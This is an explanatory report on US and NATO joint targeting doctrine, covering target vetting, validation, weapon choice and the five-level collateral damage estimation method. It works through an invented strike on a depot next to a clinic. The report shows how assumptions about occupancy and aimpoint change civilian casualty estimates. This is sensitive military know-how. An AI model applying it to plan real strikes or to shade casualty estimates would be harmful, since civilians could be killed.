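# Human judgment in the joint targeting cycle: deliberate targeting, dynamic targeting and autonomy

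## What is the joint targeting cycle?

Joint targeting is the process by which US and NATO forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or some other action to each target, carry out the attack and assess the result. "Joint" means that more than one service takes part. A joint force commander oversees component commanders for air, land, sea and special operations forces, and the process exists partly to decide which of them strikes which targets. Doctrine divides the work into a cycle of six phases, which starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment that informs the next cycle. Staffs can begin one phase before finishing another.

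The fullest public account of the American process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* of September 2018. A 2024 edition has replaced it but is not public. Readers need a military access card to open current joint publications online, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of March 2025. The 2018 text still seems a sound guide to the framework, since the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) has the same six phases under the same names, though details of procedure may well have changed. NATO's counterpart is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which the GlobalSpec standards catalogue still lists as the most current version.

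### What counts as a target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs some function for the adversary and that the force is considering acting against. It may be a facility, a piece of equipment, an organisation, an individual or something "virtual", such as a website. So something can be a target while analysts are still checking it, well before anyone has permission to strike. A target's importance depends on the commander's objectives. For example, a fuel depot is worth attacking if the loss of fuel would stop something the commander wants stopped. Staffs therefore study whole systems, such as an air defence network with its radars, missile sites, airfields and fuel, before they settle on single objects.

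NATO defines a target more broadly, as any place, object, person or group against which a force can use a lethal or non-lethal capability to create a physical or psychological effect, including changes in people's attitudes and behaviour. The American definition depends on what the target does for the enemy, while NATO's depends on what effect an action could have on the target. A neutral town's opinion of the war could therefore be a target under NATO's definition but hardly under the American one. In one of its ten reservations to the NATO publication, the United States declared that it does not define a target so broadly and that it may follow its own doctrine when it joins NATO targeting.

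Germany raised the opposite objection. It read the 2021 edition as limiting targets to the adversary, and said it would keep to the understanding in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016), under which targets can come from any actor that the commander's plan addresses. The British government's web page for the doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017), updated when the new edition came out, still describes a process aimed at "a range of actors, not only against an adversary". So the allies do not fully agree on how broad the definition is. The disagreement matters mostly for influence operations, because under any of these readings bombs may be aimed only at lawful military objectives.

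### The six phases

The table lists the products and decision-makers from US doctrine. NATO's names differ slightly, and the 2021 edition of its doctrine reordered the title of phase 1 to put the commander's intent first.

| Phase | US name | NATO name | Main product | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's objectives, targeting guidance, and intent | Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance | Objectives, priorities, identification criteria, delegations of authority | Joint force commander, within political guidance |
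| 2 | Target development and prioritization | Target development | A file on each target, lists of validated targets, a draft priority list | A target validation board or similar body; the joint force commander is ultimately responsible |
| 3 | Capabilities analysis | Capabilities analysis | Feasible pairings of weapon and target, with estimates of effect and of civilian harm | Component commanders, using specialists' estimates |
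| 4 | Commander's decision and force assignment | Commander's decision, force planning and assignment | The approved priority list and tasking orders to units | Joint force commander or a delegate, usually after review by the joint targeting coordination board |
| 5 | Mission planning and force execution | Mission planning and force execution | Unit plans and the strikes themselves | Component commanders and whoever holds authority to approve the strike |
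| 6 | Combat assessment | Assessment | Estimates of damage, of weapon performance and of harm to civilians; advice on striking again | Analysts estimate; a commander decides on any further strike |

In Phase 1, the commander ranks the priorities, says which kinds of target would justify dropping other work, sets the criteria for identifying them and names the people who may make later decisions on the commander's behalf. Much of the work in the other five phases is applying that guidance to particular cases.

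Phase 2 turns a large body of intelligence into target lists. Analysts build a file on each candidate, and some candidates go through vetting, a check that the intelligence is accurate. Validation then determines whether striking the target would serve the objectives and comply with the law. Component commands nominate validated targets for a given period, and the staff merges the nominations into one draft ranking, the joint integrated prioritized target list. Phase 3 adds the weapons and estimates of their likely effects.

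In phase 4 the commander approves, rejects or changes the draft target list. The draft often holds more targets than the force can strike in the period, so the staff marks a cut line where resources will probably run out. The line is only an estimate, and the force may skip a target above it because something more urgent came up, or strike one below it. Before approval, the list is reviewed by the joint targeting coordination board, which is normally chaired by the deputy commander, the head of operations or a component commander. The board works on the days ahead, while changes on the day itself go through the operations staff. Component commanders can normally make those changes without consulting the board again, provided they stay within the joint force commander's guidance.

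### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

That split between the coming days and the current day underlies the main division in targeting doctrine. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the force knows about and plans for in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the force identifies or selects too late for the planned cycle, and it usually takes place in the current 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that the labels describe timing and planning, not the kind of target, so the same radar could fall under either.

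Each category has two subtypes. Planned targets are either scheduled or on-call. A scheduled target has a set time for the strike, such as a depot that aircraft will hit at three in the morning. An on-call target has no set time, because the commander expects to locate it later. For example, a force might choose the weapon and agree the procedure for striking a mobile missile launcher, then wait for the launcher to appear. Staffs plan for on-call targets deliberately, but crews normally strike them through the dynamic process, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA).

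In dynamic targeting, an unscheduled target is one the force already knows and has on its lists but did not plan to strike in this cycle. Perhaps nobody nominated it, it fell short of the priority list, or the staff did not expect it to be within reach. Older publications call this subtype "unplanned"; the 2018 edition changed the word. An unanticipated target is one the force did not know about or did not expect to find there, so it is not on any list when a sensor first detects it. A crew diverted to an unscheduled target can use a file that analysts built over weeks, but for an unanticipated target somebody has to start and finish the file before the opportunity passes.

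Formally, the same general requirements of diligence apply to dynamic strikes as to deliberate ones. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that staffs may describe a dynamic target in less detail. The Joint Chiefs treat the target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for a strike, and people have to judge under time pressure whether there is enough.

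Time-sensitive targets can be deliberate or dynamic. They need an immediate response because they threaten friendly forces or civilians, or because they are valuable and fleeting. The doctrine's examples are a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction that has just come into view and a sought-after enemy leader who has just been located. Only the joint force commander may designate a target as time-sensitive, and in doing so accepts a higher risk of error or harm for the sake of speed. Strikes on these targets are mostly dynamic but rely mostly on deliberate planning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the key is "performing as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance".

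A "sensitive" target is different from a time-sensitive one. The president or the secretary of defense must review it, usually because of expected civilian harm or political fallout. A target can be both, as when a missile site poses an immediate threat and a strike on it would exceed the permitted estimate of collateral damage. The rules then require both speed and referral to Washington.

### Authority, rules and law

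Target engagement authority is the power to approve a strike on a given kind of target, and the term also refers to the person or post that holds this power. NATO added it to its list of definitions in 2021. In American practice, greater expected harm or political risk moves the decision to a higher level, as far as the president for sensitive targets. When time is short, the authority moves to a lower level. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want it to rest with the command post that has the best information and direct communication with the crews, and they observe that lower-level authority speeds the strike. A commander who delegates in this way saves minutes but loses a chance to review the case.

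Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom forces may use force. They combine law with policy, so they can forbid an attack that the law would allow. The president, the secretary of defense and operational commanders issue them for U.S. forces, and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves them for NATO. Subordinate commanders who find them too restrictive can ask for supplemental measures. A strike needs both permission under the rules of engagement and approval from someone with engagement authority. An officer may have the authority to approve attacks on vehicles, for example, but the rules may still forbid an attack on a particular vehicle in a particular place.

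Beneath both lies the law of war, which the allies also call the law of armed conflict. Three of its duties govern targeting decisions:

- Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives and never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment.
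- Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions are the positive steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, such as warning them where surprise is not necessary, and calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful one.

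Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection for as long as they do so. Buildings can also gain and lose protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school that becomes a military objective when enemy troops occupy it and may stop being one when they abandon it. A correct finding about a target's status can therefore become wrong within days, and someone has to notice when it does.

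Under NATO's text, if there is doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed not to be contributing to military action. The United States rejected this presumption in its 2021 reservations, arguing that it has no basis in customary law and could require more certainty than combat allows. The disagreement has some practical importance because much of targeting consists of deciding what to do about buildings and people whose status is uncertain.

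### Three kinds of human act

"Human judgment" can refer to any of three acts in this process. The first is setting rules before any particular strike is in view, as when a commander writes the criteria for time-sensitive targets or a government approves rules of engagement. The second is judging a particular target, by looking at the evidence about a building or person and deciding whether it is what the analysts believe it to be and whether an attack would be lawful. The third is authorising a particular strike. The same person may do all three, but more often different people do them, in different places and sometimes weeks apart.

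A case from Afghanistan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff adapted from a 2004 artillery journal shows how they fit together. Combined Joint Task Force 180, a US-led headquarters, had selected a target in the Sami Ghar mountains for a lethal strike. Analysts established a pattern in its movements from intercepted signals, informants' reports and imagery. Meanwhile, radio broadcasts told civilians to keep out of the area. After dark on 16 September 2003, the target appeared near an isolated village. Staff used imagery to check the likely collateral damage against the requirements of US Central Command, which was responsible for the region. An AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and fired. The task force counted eight enemy dead.

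The rules in this case were Central Command's requirements, which existed before anyone had found the target. Analysts judged the target over a longer period than the crew, who judged it again from the air in the dark. The Joint Chiefs do not name who cleared the gunship to fire. The attackers reported this case as a success and counted the dead themselves, so it is better evidence of how the process should run than of how reliably it runs that way.

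With a scheduled target, days can separate these acts, leaving time to question each one before the next. Dynamic targeting shortens the time between them. If the aircraft that detects a target also carries weapons, the Joint Chiefs expect that finding and locating it may happen almost at once and that approval may follow after "a much abbreviated coordination". The decision then depends more on the rules written beforehand, because they are the only part of it that was not made in a hurry.

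### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software can be used in the targeting cycle without taking decisions away from people. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets, weapons or courses of action to the people who decide. Such systems predate modern AI. Weaponeers, the specialists who work out how many weapons of which type a target requires, have long used models that calculate the predicted effect or the number of weapons needed from the target's size, shape and hardness and the altitude and angle of the attack. A program that scans imagery and suggests a list of possible launchers is also a decision-support system, however sophisticated it is, as long as a person must act before anything happens to those launchers.

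An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It differs from decision support in its place in the targeting sequence. The same recognition software could draw a box around a vehicle on an analyst's screen or steer a munition into that vehicle. When the software only marks the vehicle, no attack follows unless a person acts, but when it steers the munition, the attack goes ahead unless somebody manages to stop it.

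When a force uses an autonomous weapon, people still write the rules for its use, and someone authorises its activation in a given area for a given time. But that person may not know which object the weapon will strike, or when, so human judgment of the particular target is either missing or has to be made earlier, in a description of the kinds of thing the weapon may attack. A decision-support system keeps a person involved when the particular target is selected, but how much that person exercises judgment depends on the time available and on what the screen shows besides the recommendation.

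## Who decides what goes on the target list?

In deliberate targeting, several groups make separate decisions about a target before a commander approves it, and most of these groups see only part of the evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction to US commands and the agencies that support them, contains the most detailed public rules for this work. NATO cites a successor from August 2018, so some deadlines and forms may have changed.

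In an invented example, a US-led force wants to keep an enemy armoured brigade from reaching the coast. The brigade moves its tanks on heavy transporters, which it repairs at a depot on the edge of a town. A clinic stands just beyond the depot's east fence.

### From objectives to target sets

According to the Joint Targeting School's student guide (2017), planners start well above the level of the depot, by identifying the enemy's centres of gravity, meaning the main sources of its strength. They look for weaknesses in those sources and narrow them down to sets of targets, then single targets, and finally points to aim at. In one method suggested by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, analysts ask what the enemy must be able to do, what it needs to do it, and which of those needs is open to attack. The brigade in the example must be able to move its tanks, which requires roads, fuel and working transporters.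 If few workshops can repair a transporter, the workshops may be the weak point.

Political leaders set limits at this stage. In the American system, guidance from the president and the secretary of defense shapes the commander's objectives, and the secretary approves the operation plans that the target lists support. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council also approves the target sets, which are broad groups of things that work together, and the commander then chooses from them. If the Council had approved air defences and missile forces but not army logistics, the depot would be excluded before anyone opened a file on it. A targeting annex to the operation plan contains the commander's guidance and specifies who may validate targets and who may approve strikes.

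### Breaking an enemy system into parts

Target system analysis is the study of how an enemy's sites, equipment and people work together to perform a task. Analysts work down from the adversary to its target systems, their components, single targets and the elements of each target. Here the system is the enemy's ground forces, the component is vehicle maintenance and the target is the depot. The depot's elements include two repair halls, a parts store and a crane. A critical element is one that the target needs for its main function. If only the larger hall has a crane that can lift a transporter's engine, that hall is critical. The aimpoint is the exact spot on the hall that a weapon should hit.

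The Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe no single method for the analysis. They want analysts to combine figures, such as the number of transporters that the depot repairs in a week, with judgments of importance that they cannot quantify. They also want other intelligence specialists to challenge the draft. The purpose of the analysis is to find the fewest targets on which the whole system depends. Analysts would therefore drop the depot if they found that the brigade could move by rail, or that another workshop could take over the repairs within days.

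The decision about what goes on the target list is less visible than the later ones because it requires no formal vote. If the analysts judge a site unimportant, the commander may never hear of it. Much of the work happens long before any fighting. Regional commands keep target databases for their contingency plans, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect them to hand target lists, and perhaps whole target folders, to a new joint force. So somebody may have judged a depot important years before the present commander set an objective.

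### The target folder

Any major US command, military service or agency may propose a site for development as a target. Analysts then open an electronic target folder and complete it in three stages.

| Stage | What the folder must contain | Entries for the invented depot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Identity number, name, location, function, significance to the enemy | Army vehicle depot; the only workshop that can repair the brigade's transporters |
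| Intermediate | Description, full account of functions, critical elements, expected result of a strike, nearby things that a strike might harm, intelligence that a strike would cost, sources | Larger repair hall is critical; brigade would run short of transporters within a week; clinic beside the east fence; intercepts of the depot's radio would stop |
| Advanced | Vulnerability, aimpoints, suggested weapons, estimate of collateral damage | Specialists complete these during capabilities analysis, in phase 3 |

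The specialists who prepare targets, called targeteers, do not control everything in the folder. Each facility has a basic record in a national database, and an intelligence centre designated the "responsible producer" owns that record. A targeteer who believes the record gives the wrong function for a building must ask that centre to change it. The folder must also include material that does not fit into the database, such as drone video, so that other agencies can review it.

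Before the folder goes to those agencies, the joint force must run an independent quality check. The reviewer assesses whether the folder meets the intermediate standard and is properly documented. If the folder fails, it goes back to its author with an explanation. If it passes, the depot becomes a "candidate target".

### Vetting

The intelligence agencies can now vet the depot. The regular voters are the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts signals. The joint force can invite others to vote. If the target lies in another joint force's area, that force also votes.

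The agencies check nine items, including the target's location, its function, its critical elements and the sources behind the target folder. Each agency votes within its own field of intelligence. It can concur, concur with comments, nonconcur with a stated reason, or abstain because it has no relevant expertise or reporting. The agencies normally have ten working days for a batch of about twenty targets, or 48 hours if the joint force can show an urgent need. Nobody may change the intelligence in the folder during the vote.

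In the depot's case, the NGA might agree about the repair hall but point out that an unlabelled building by the fence is a clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's sample folders include a similar comment, in which the agency asks for an "Unidentified Area" to be relabelled "Recreation Area" and added to the list of things that a strike might harm. If the Defense Intelligence Agency knew that the brigade had moved its repairs elsewhere, it would vote to nonconcur. But an agency that only thought the depot was too close to the clinic could not vote against it for that reason, because the votes are about accuracy. It could only ask for restrictions on the target in its comments.

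A commander may skip vetting and accept the risk, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against it, particularly for targets in towns and sites with both military and civilian uses. This seems to mean that a nonconcur vote cannot stop a target by itself. If an agency doesn't answer, the staff must record that no vote arrived, rather than count it as an abstention, and tell the person who will validate the target.

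Four concurring votes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each agency checks the folder against its own intelligence, and the folder's author may have used the same reports. If those reports all rely on one old, mistaken entry, the agencies can all agree with the author and still be wrong.

### Validation

The command must validate every candidate target, whether or not the agencies have vetted it, by checking it against the objectives, the law and the rules of engagement. The joint force commander is responsible for the decision but can delegate it to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. A legal adviser gives the commander or delegate a recommendation on the target's legal status and any restrictions on attacking it.

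The deciding officer would have the depot's folder, the agencies' votes and the legal advice. The officer might accept every fact in the folder and still reject the depot, for example because the plan has changed and the force now wants to let the brigade advance into a trap. A candidate that fails validation comes off all the target lists for that plan.

American commands validate a target twice. The first validation makes it valid for planning and puts it on the lists from which planners choose. The second, part of approving the prioritised list, makes it valid for engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist on the distinction because rules of engagement and estimates of civilian harm keep changing, and they do not want a temporary obstacle to remove a target from planning altogether. The clinic therefore need not keep the depot off the planning lists, and a "validated" target may be one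 that the force could not strike today.

NATO dropped vetting from the 2021 edition of its targeting doctrine, describing it as a national responsibility. Its intelligence staff instead carry out "quality control" on the intelligence, and validation covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources as well as the law and the commander's objectives. NATO's validation board therefore does some of the checking that the United States assigns to its intelligence agencies. The joint task force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff.

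NATO also expects a gender adviser to contribute an analysis while staffs develop a target. If the clinic were a maternity clinic, the adviser might point out that patients stay there overnight. In a reservation, the United States declined to require this review, saying that its own doctrine requires review by intelligence, operations and legal staff, and that it has no role similar to the gender adviser's.

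### When somebody must look again

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staffs to monitor listed targets continually. A significant change in what a target does is one of two events in particular that lead to a new review. If the army abandoned the depot and a food charity moved in, the target would need vetting again, but this would happen only if somebody noticed the change.

The other event is the passage of time. Each joint force sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be, so the protection this offers depends on the limit each force chooses. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the staff must notify the validation authority and take the target off the list. To return, the target should go through both vetting and validation, which is odd because it could have joined the list without vetting in the first place. Under the instruction, commands should also review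 the lists for existing plans at least every three years.

Both rules are about the target's own function, so a clinic that opened last month beside an unchanged depot would not clearly lead to new vetting. Unless an analyst happened to update the folder, the people estimating civilian harm would have to find the clinic themselves.

### No-strike and restricted lists

This work can produce three lists. The joint target list holds validated targets without special restrictions. The restricted target list holds valid military targets that the force may attack only under certain conditions, or may not attack for the time being. The no-strike list names places and other entities protected by the law or the rules of engagement, and is not a target list. NATO also allows entries on it for policy reasons.

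In the example, the clinic goes on the no-strike list and the depot on the restricted list. The restriction might forbid any attack during the clinic's opening hours. Staff must record exactly what it forbids, who imposed it, when and why, how long it lasts and who may lift it. The last detail matters because whoever can lift the restriction can undo the validating officer's compromise without reconsidering whether the depot is a lawful target.

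NATO allies disagree about when a place loses its protection from attack. Suppose soldiers store engines in a hospital's back rooms while doctors treat patients in the front. Under NATO's text, a hospital that still provides medical treatment counts as "dual use" and keeps its protected status, and a force may attack it only once its protected function has ceased. The United States rejected this passage. In its view, an object either is a military objective or is not, and it loses its protected status when it is put to military use. It argued that otherwise an enemy could protect a command post by placing it in a building that kept its original function.

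Germany came to a similar conclusion through its definition of a dual-use facility, which it always regards as a military objective. NATO's definition says that such a facility may or may not be one. Staffs from different countries could therefore look at the same photographs of a clinic and disagree about whether it still belongs on the no-strike list. Even if they agreed that it had become a military objective, they would have to weigh the expected harm to the patients.

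### Nomination and approval

Being on a planning list does not lead to a strike unless a component command or another staff nominates the target. The land component might nominate the depot because its own troops would have to face the brigade. If no one does, the depot stays on the list.

A working group or the staff of the air operations centre then drafts the ranking from the commander's priorities and the competing nominations. They might put the depot well below the radars that threaten friendly aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow the joint force commander to delegate drafting and ranking the list to the air operations centre. In another of its reservations, the United States recommended that NATO model its process on the American one, in which the centre typically drafts the list, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre then uses it to plan air attacks and assign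 tasks. The air component's staff may therefore rank the army's depot against their own component's nominations, which gives the land component a strong reason to send somebody to the coordination board.

By the time the board meets, specialists have normally proposed a weapon for the depot and estimated the harm to the clinic. Board members see the draft ranking and the restrictions, and can recommend moving the depot down the list or taking it off. If the estimated harm exceeds the operation's limit, the depot is a sensitive target and the decision goes to Washington. Otherwise the joint force commander decides, and may send the depot back for another option. The commander may also delegate approval of the whole list to a subordinate joint force commander.

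In this case the commander approves the depot for attack at night only, and it goes on the joint integrated prioritized target list. In NATO, the same step produces a joint prioritised target list, which is a formal order to the component commands to engage the targets on it. Each component gets its own extract, and the land component may find that its depot has been assigned to the air component. Sensitive targets need further review at NATO's strategic level, by member governments, or both. Even when the alliance has approved a target, national law can limit what a country's forces may do.

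### What goes on record

American staffs must enter the agencies' votes and comments in the target database, along with the validation result, any restrictions and the decisions about lists. When a target leaves a list, someone must record when and why. An investigator could find out how each agency voted on the depot and who limited attacks to the night. The investigator might have to search beyond the database, however, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat it as a working tool, not an archive. Once a plan and its lists are approved, staffs should immediately delete the earlier versions or store them offline.

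The record contains much less about what each person checked personally. The commander who approves the list relies on the validating officer for the depot's legal status. That officer relies on the folder and the votes for the depot's function, which the folder's author may have taken from another organisation's facility record. The rules for validation and approval require the decision to be recorded, but they do not require the decider to record having looked at a recent image. At the advanced stage, when a command asks outside producers for target material, the request should include a statement that each facility and critical element is still present. This is only a partial safeguard, because the statement covers the depot and may leave out the building next door.

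Blank or negative entries are especially hard to interpret. In the instruction's sample folder for an invented shipping company, the entry on collateral damage reads "No collateral damage considerations submitted during IC Vetting" (IC is the intelligence community). Yet a few lines later, the NGA's vote includes a recommendation to add a collateral damage statement the agency had provided. The author evidently copied the vote from another sample, which did no harm. If a real folder for the depot had the same collateral damage entry, the commander could not tell whether an analyst had looked for a clinic and found none or nobody had looked.

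## What human judgments go into choosing a weapon and estimating civilian harm?

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists work out how a force could strike a target and what other effects the strike would have. In the invented depot example, they would choose a bomb for the larger repair hall and estimate how many people it would kill or injure in the clinic by the fence. Both tasks rely on formulas and test data, but people must also supply numbers that tests can't provide.

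The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this phase into four steps. Analysts look for the target's vulnerabilities, a component command matches weapons or non-lethal means to them, and staff discard infeasible options, such as bombing in a country where the force isn't allowed to use lethal weapons. Staff then estimate the effects of the remaining options, including harm to civilians and later consequences such as diplomatic trouble or the cost of rebuilding.

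### How many bombs the target needs

In weaponeering, the usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aimpoint within which half the weapons land. If the misses scatter equally in all directions and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance that a weapon lands within a distance R of the aimpoint is:

P(within R) = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

At a distance of one CEP the formula gives 50%, and at two CEPs it gives 94%.

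All figures for the depot in this section are invented. Suppose the bomb has a CEP of 5 metres and must land within 6 metres of the hall's crane to wreck it. The formula gives 63%. If one bomb in ten fails to explode, the chance that a single bomb wrecks the crane falls to 57%. Call that chance p. If n bombs succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them wrecks the crane is:

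1 − (1 − p)^n

Two bombs give an 81% chance of success, three give 92% and four give 97%. A commander who wants at least an 80% chance therefore needs two bombs, and one who wants at least 95% needs four. The choice between 80% and 95% is a human judgment that can't be derived from the test data.

Treating each bomb's chance of success as independent is a strong assumption, because bombs aimed at the same coordinates share any error in them. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the coordinates are for the wrong hall, adding more bombs cannot raise the chance of success above 90%.

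### Measured and chosen inputs

The Joint Targeting School's steps for weaponeers include choosing the effect and the probability of damage they want. Estimates of the weapon's accuracy, reliability and explosive effects come from tests, computer models and combat records. Analysts can measure the hall from imagery but may have to guess the thickness of its roof.

The choice of effect can matter more than any measurement. "Stop the repairs" might mean wrecking the crane or demolishing the hall. Wrecking the crane takes a smaller bomb, but the enemy might bring in a mobile crane within days. Demolishing the hall stops repairs for longer, but it requires a bigger explosion near the clinic and deprives the attacking force of a workshop if it later captures the town. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want these estimates to account for repair times and later reuse, so the weaponeer needs some idea of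 how the campaign will go.

The results are averages over many attacks and do not predict the outcome of a single one. They apply only to the conditions the weaponeer assumed, such as the altitude and angle of the attack. They do not account for whether the aircraft will reach the depot, which planners calculate separately in phase 4.

### The five levels of collateral damage estimation

US forces estimate civilian harm with a standard method. The most recent detailed text available seems to be the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Later editions have replaced it, so some details below may be out of date. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites the July 2024 edition, CJCSI 3160.01E, and describes a five-day course that qualifies people as collateral damage analysts.

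The method relies on the collateral effects radius, the distance from an explosion at which the risk to civilians falls to the method's acceptable level. The radius includes an allowance for the weapon missing and for errors in the target's location. This allowance uses the circle that contains 90% of the weapons, rather than the 50% used for CEP. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that circle is about 1.8 times as wide as the CEP circle, or 9 metres for the depot's bomb.

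The analyst draws the radius around the aimpoint or the outline of the target. If nothing inside it needs protection, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally ends. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level, where a more specific choice of weapon usually gives a smaller radius.

| Level | Question | What ends the analysis | Limits on the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
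| 1 | Has somebody identified the target, do the rules permit attacking it, and is anything protected within reach of any conventional weapon? | Nothing at risk in the area. Without identification or a valid target, the process stops and no strike follows | Almost none |
| 2 | Would guided weapons in general spare what is nearby? | Nothing at risk within the smaller radius | Guided weapons only |
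| 3 | Would a particular warhead and fuze spare it? | Nothing at risk within that warhead's radius | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, and sometimes a set fuze |
| 4 | Would an explosion below ground or inside the target spare the buildings nearby? | Nearby buildings lie outside the blast radius | A delayed fuze in most cases, and sometimes a direction of attack |
| 5 | How many civilians would the strike kill or injure? | The analyst compares the estimate with the operation's threshold | The weapon limits already found, and sometimes a time of day |

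A "low" estimate still allows some risk. At the first three levels, it means less than a 10% chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open in a summer uniform. At level 4, it means less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings from the blast. That standard assumes civilians are indoors, where a collapsing building is the main danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that nobody has properly characterised the debris thrown by a blast, although forces have seen it endanger civilians.

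Some targets need a casualty estimate whatever the distances. They include dual-use sites and targets where the enemy holds people as human shields.

The estimate also determines who may approve the strike. If it is low, whoever holds engagement authority under the rules of engagement normally decides. A final estimate of "high" is possible only at level 5, and the secretary of defense or the president then decides, unless orders have delegated the decision. The decision may also go to Washington despite a low estimate if, for example, the strike could release toxic chemicals.

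Measures that protect civilians often involve a trade-off. Setting a bomb to explode underground contains its fragments but throws up debris from the crater. An explosion in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to people in the open, so the analyst has to judge where people will be. The direction of attack also matters because most fragments and debris fly forward. However, a crew under fire may be unable to follow the recommended heading. Each added restriction can make the attack riskier for the crew or less likely to succeed.

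### The depot's casualty estimate

Suppose the clinic's nearest wall is 55 metres from the aimpoint. The radius for the chosen bomb is 90 metres at level 3 and 70 metres at level 4, so the clinic is still inside it and the analyst must estimate casualties. The clinic has one floor of 6,000 square feet, half of it within 70 metres of the aimpoint. The formula is:

Casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

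The casualty factor has only two values. It is 1 for people outdoors and for any building that extends into the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for a building that only the outer half reaches, as in this case. The density of people comes from a table of building types that the regional command maintains. Suppose the table gives 10 people per 1,000 square feet for a clinic by day and 2 at night.

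The daytime estimate is 3 × 10 × 0.25 = 7.5, which the analyst rounds up to 8. The night estimate is 1.5, rounded up to 2. If the operation's threshold is 5, the result is "low" with the restriction "Night attack only", and a daytime strike would need approval from Washington. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic as described | 8 | 2 |
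| Maternity clinic, with 8 people per 1,000 square feet at night | 8 | 6 |
| Aimpoint 21 metres closer to the clinic | 60 | 12 |
| Analyst mistakes the clinic for a warehouse, with 0.4 people per 1,000 square feet | 1 | 1 |

If patients stay overnight, the night estimate exceeds the threshold. Moving the aimpoint from the crane to the end of the hall nearest the clinic has a larger effect because it brings the whole clinic within the radius and part of it into the inner half. The affected area doubles and the casualty factor rises fourfold, so the estimate becomes eight times as large. The weaponeer's choice of aimpoint could therefore change who has to approve the strike.

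Unless the command has set its own hours, "night" is assumed to begin at the end of evening nautical twilight, when the sun is 12 degrees below the horizon. In winter, a clinic with evening appointments could still be full then. An analyst may replace the standard figures with observations of when people come and go, but the refined estimate is valid only as long as somebody keeps those observations current.

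The estimate also depends on who works at the depot. If civilians run it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff classify it as dual-use, and the analyst counts everyone in the affected part as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. Ten mechanics on the day shift would raise the daytime estimate from 8 to 18 if they were civilians, but would not change it if they were soldiers.

The formula as written has no term for the number of bombs. Three guided bombs on the same aimpoint therefore seem to produce the same estimate as one, although each one could stray and hit the clinic. A commander who asks for a higher probability of damage could increase the danger without changing the casualty estimate.

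### When a building is not what the file says

In the warehouse case, the analyst does the arithmetic correctly and gets an estimate of 1 for a strike at noon, when 60 people are in the clinic. The estimate is below the threshold, so a local commander could approve the strike without restricting its timing. Later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake because they all start from the same description of the building.

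An error about the target itself is worse. If nobody has noticed that a food charity now occupies the repair hall, the estimate leaves out the people in it, and the night figure is still 2 however many aid workers are sleeping there.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, operational feedback indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. Positive identification (PID) is therefore the first step of level 1, and the process stops without it. But the analyst who makes the estimate is not mainly responsible for the identification. In *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing by the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, the opening question was "Can I PID the object I want to affect?" In 2015 the question became whether somebody had established PID.

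The analyst is more directly responsible for finding the clinic. The method requires the analyst to search the area around the target, using imagery where possible, for protected buildings missing from the no-strike list. If the latest usable image is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk, but the estimate can go ahead.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several limits of the estimate. It assumes that the weapon works as designed and that the crew carries out the attack as planned. It leaves out explosions that the strike sets off, such as those of stored ammunition or fuel. The standard radii assume rolling ground and soft soil, and they may be too small for flat, open terrain.

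It also leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as a family driving past the depot at two in the morning. Analysts are supposed to include predictable crowds, such as spectators at a football match or people in rush-hour traffic, but they can include the spectators only if someone knows about the match.

Tank guns do not require an estimate, nor do aircraft guns and rockets of 105 millimetres or less when used as direct-fire weapons. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger from these weapons comes from where the rounds land, not from the size of each explosion. The crew and commander must still meet the legal duties of distinction and proportionality, but they do so without using the five levels.

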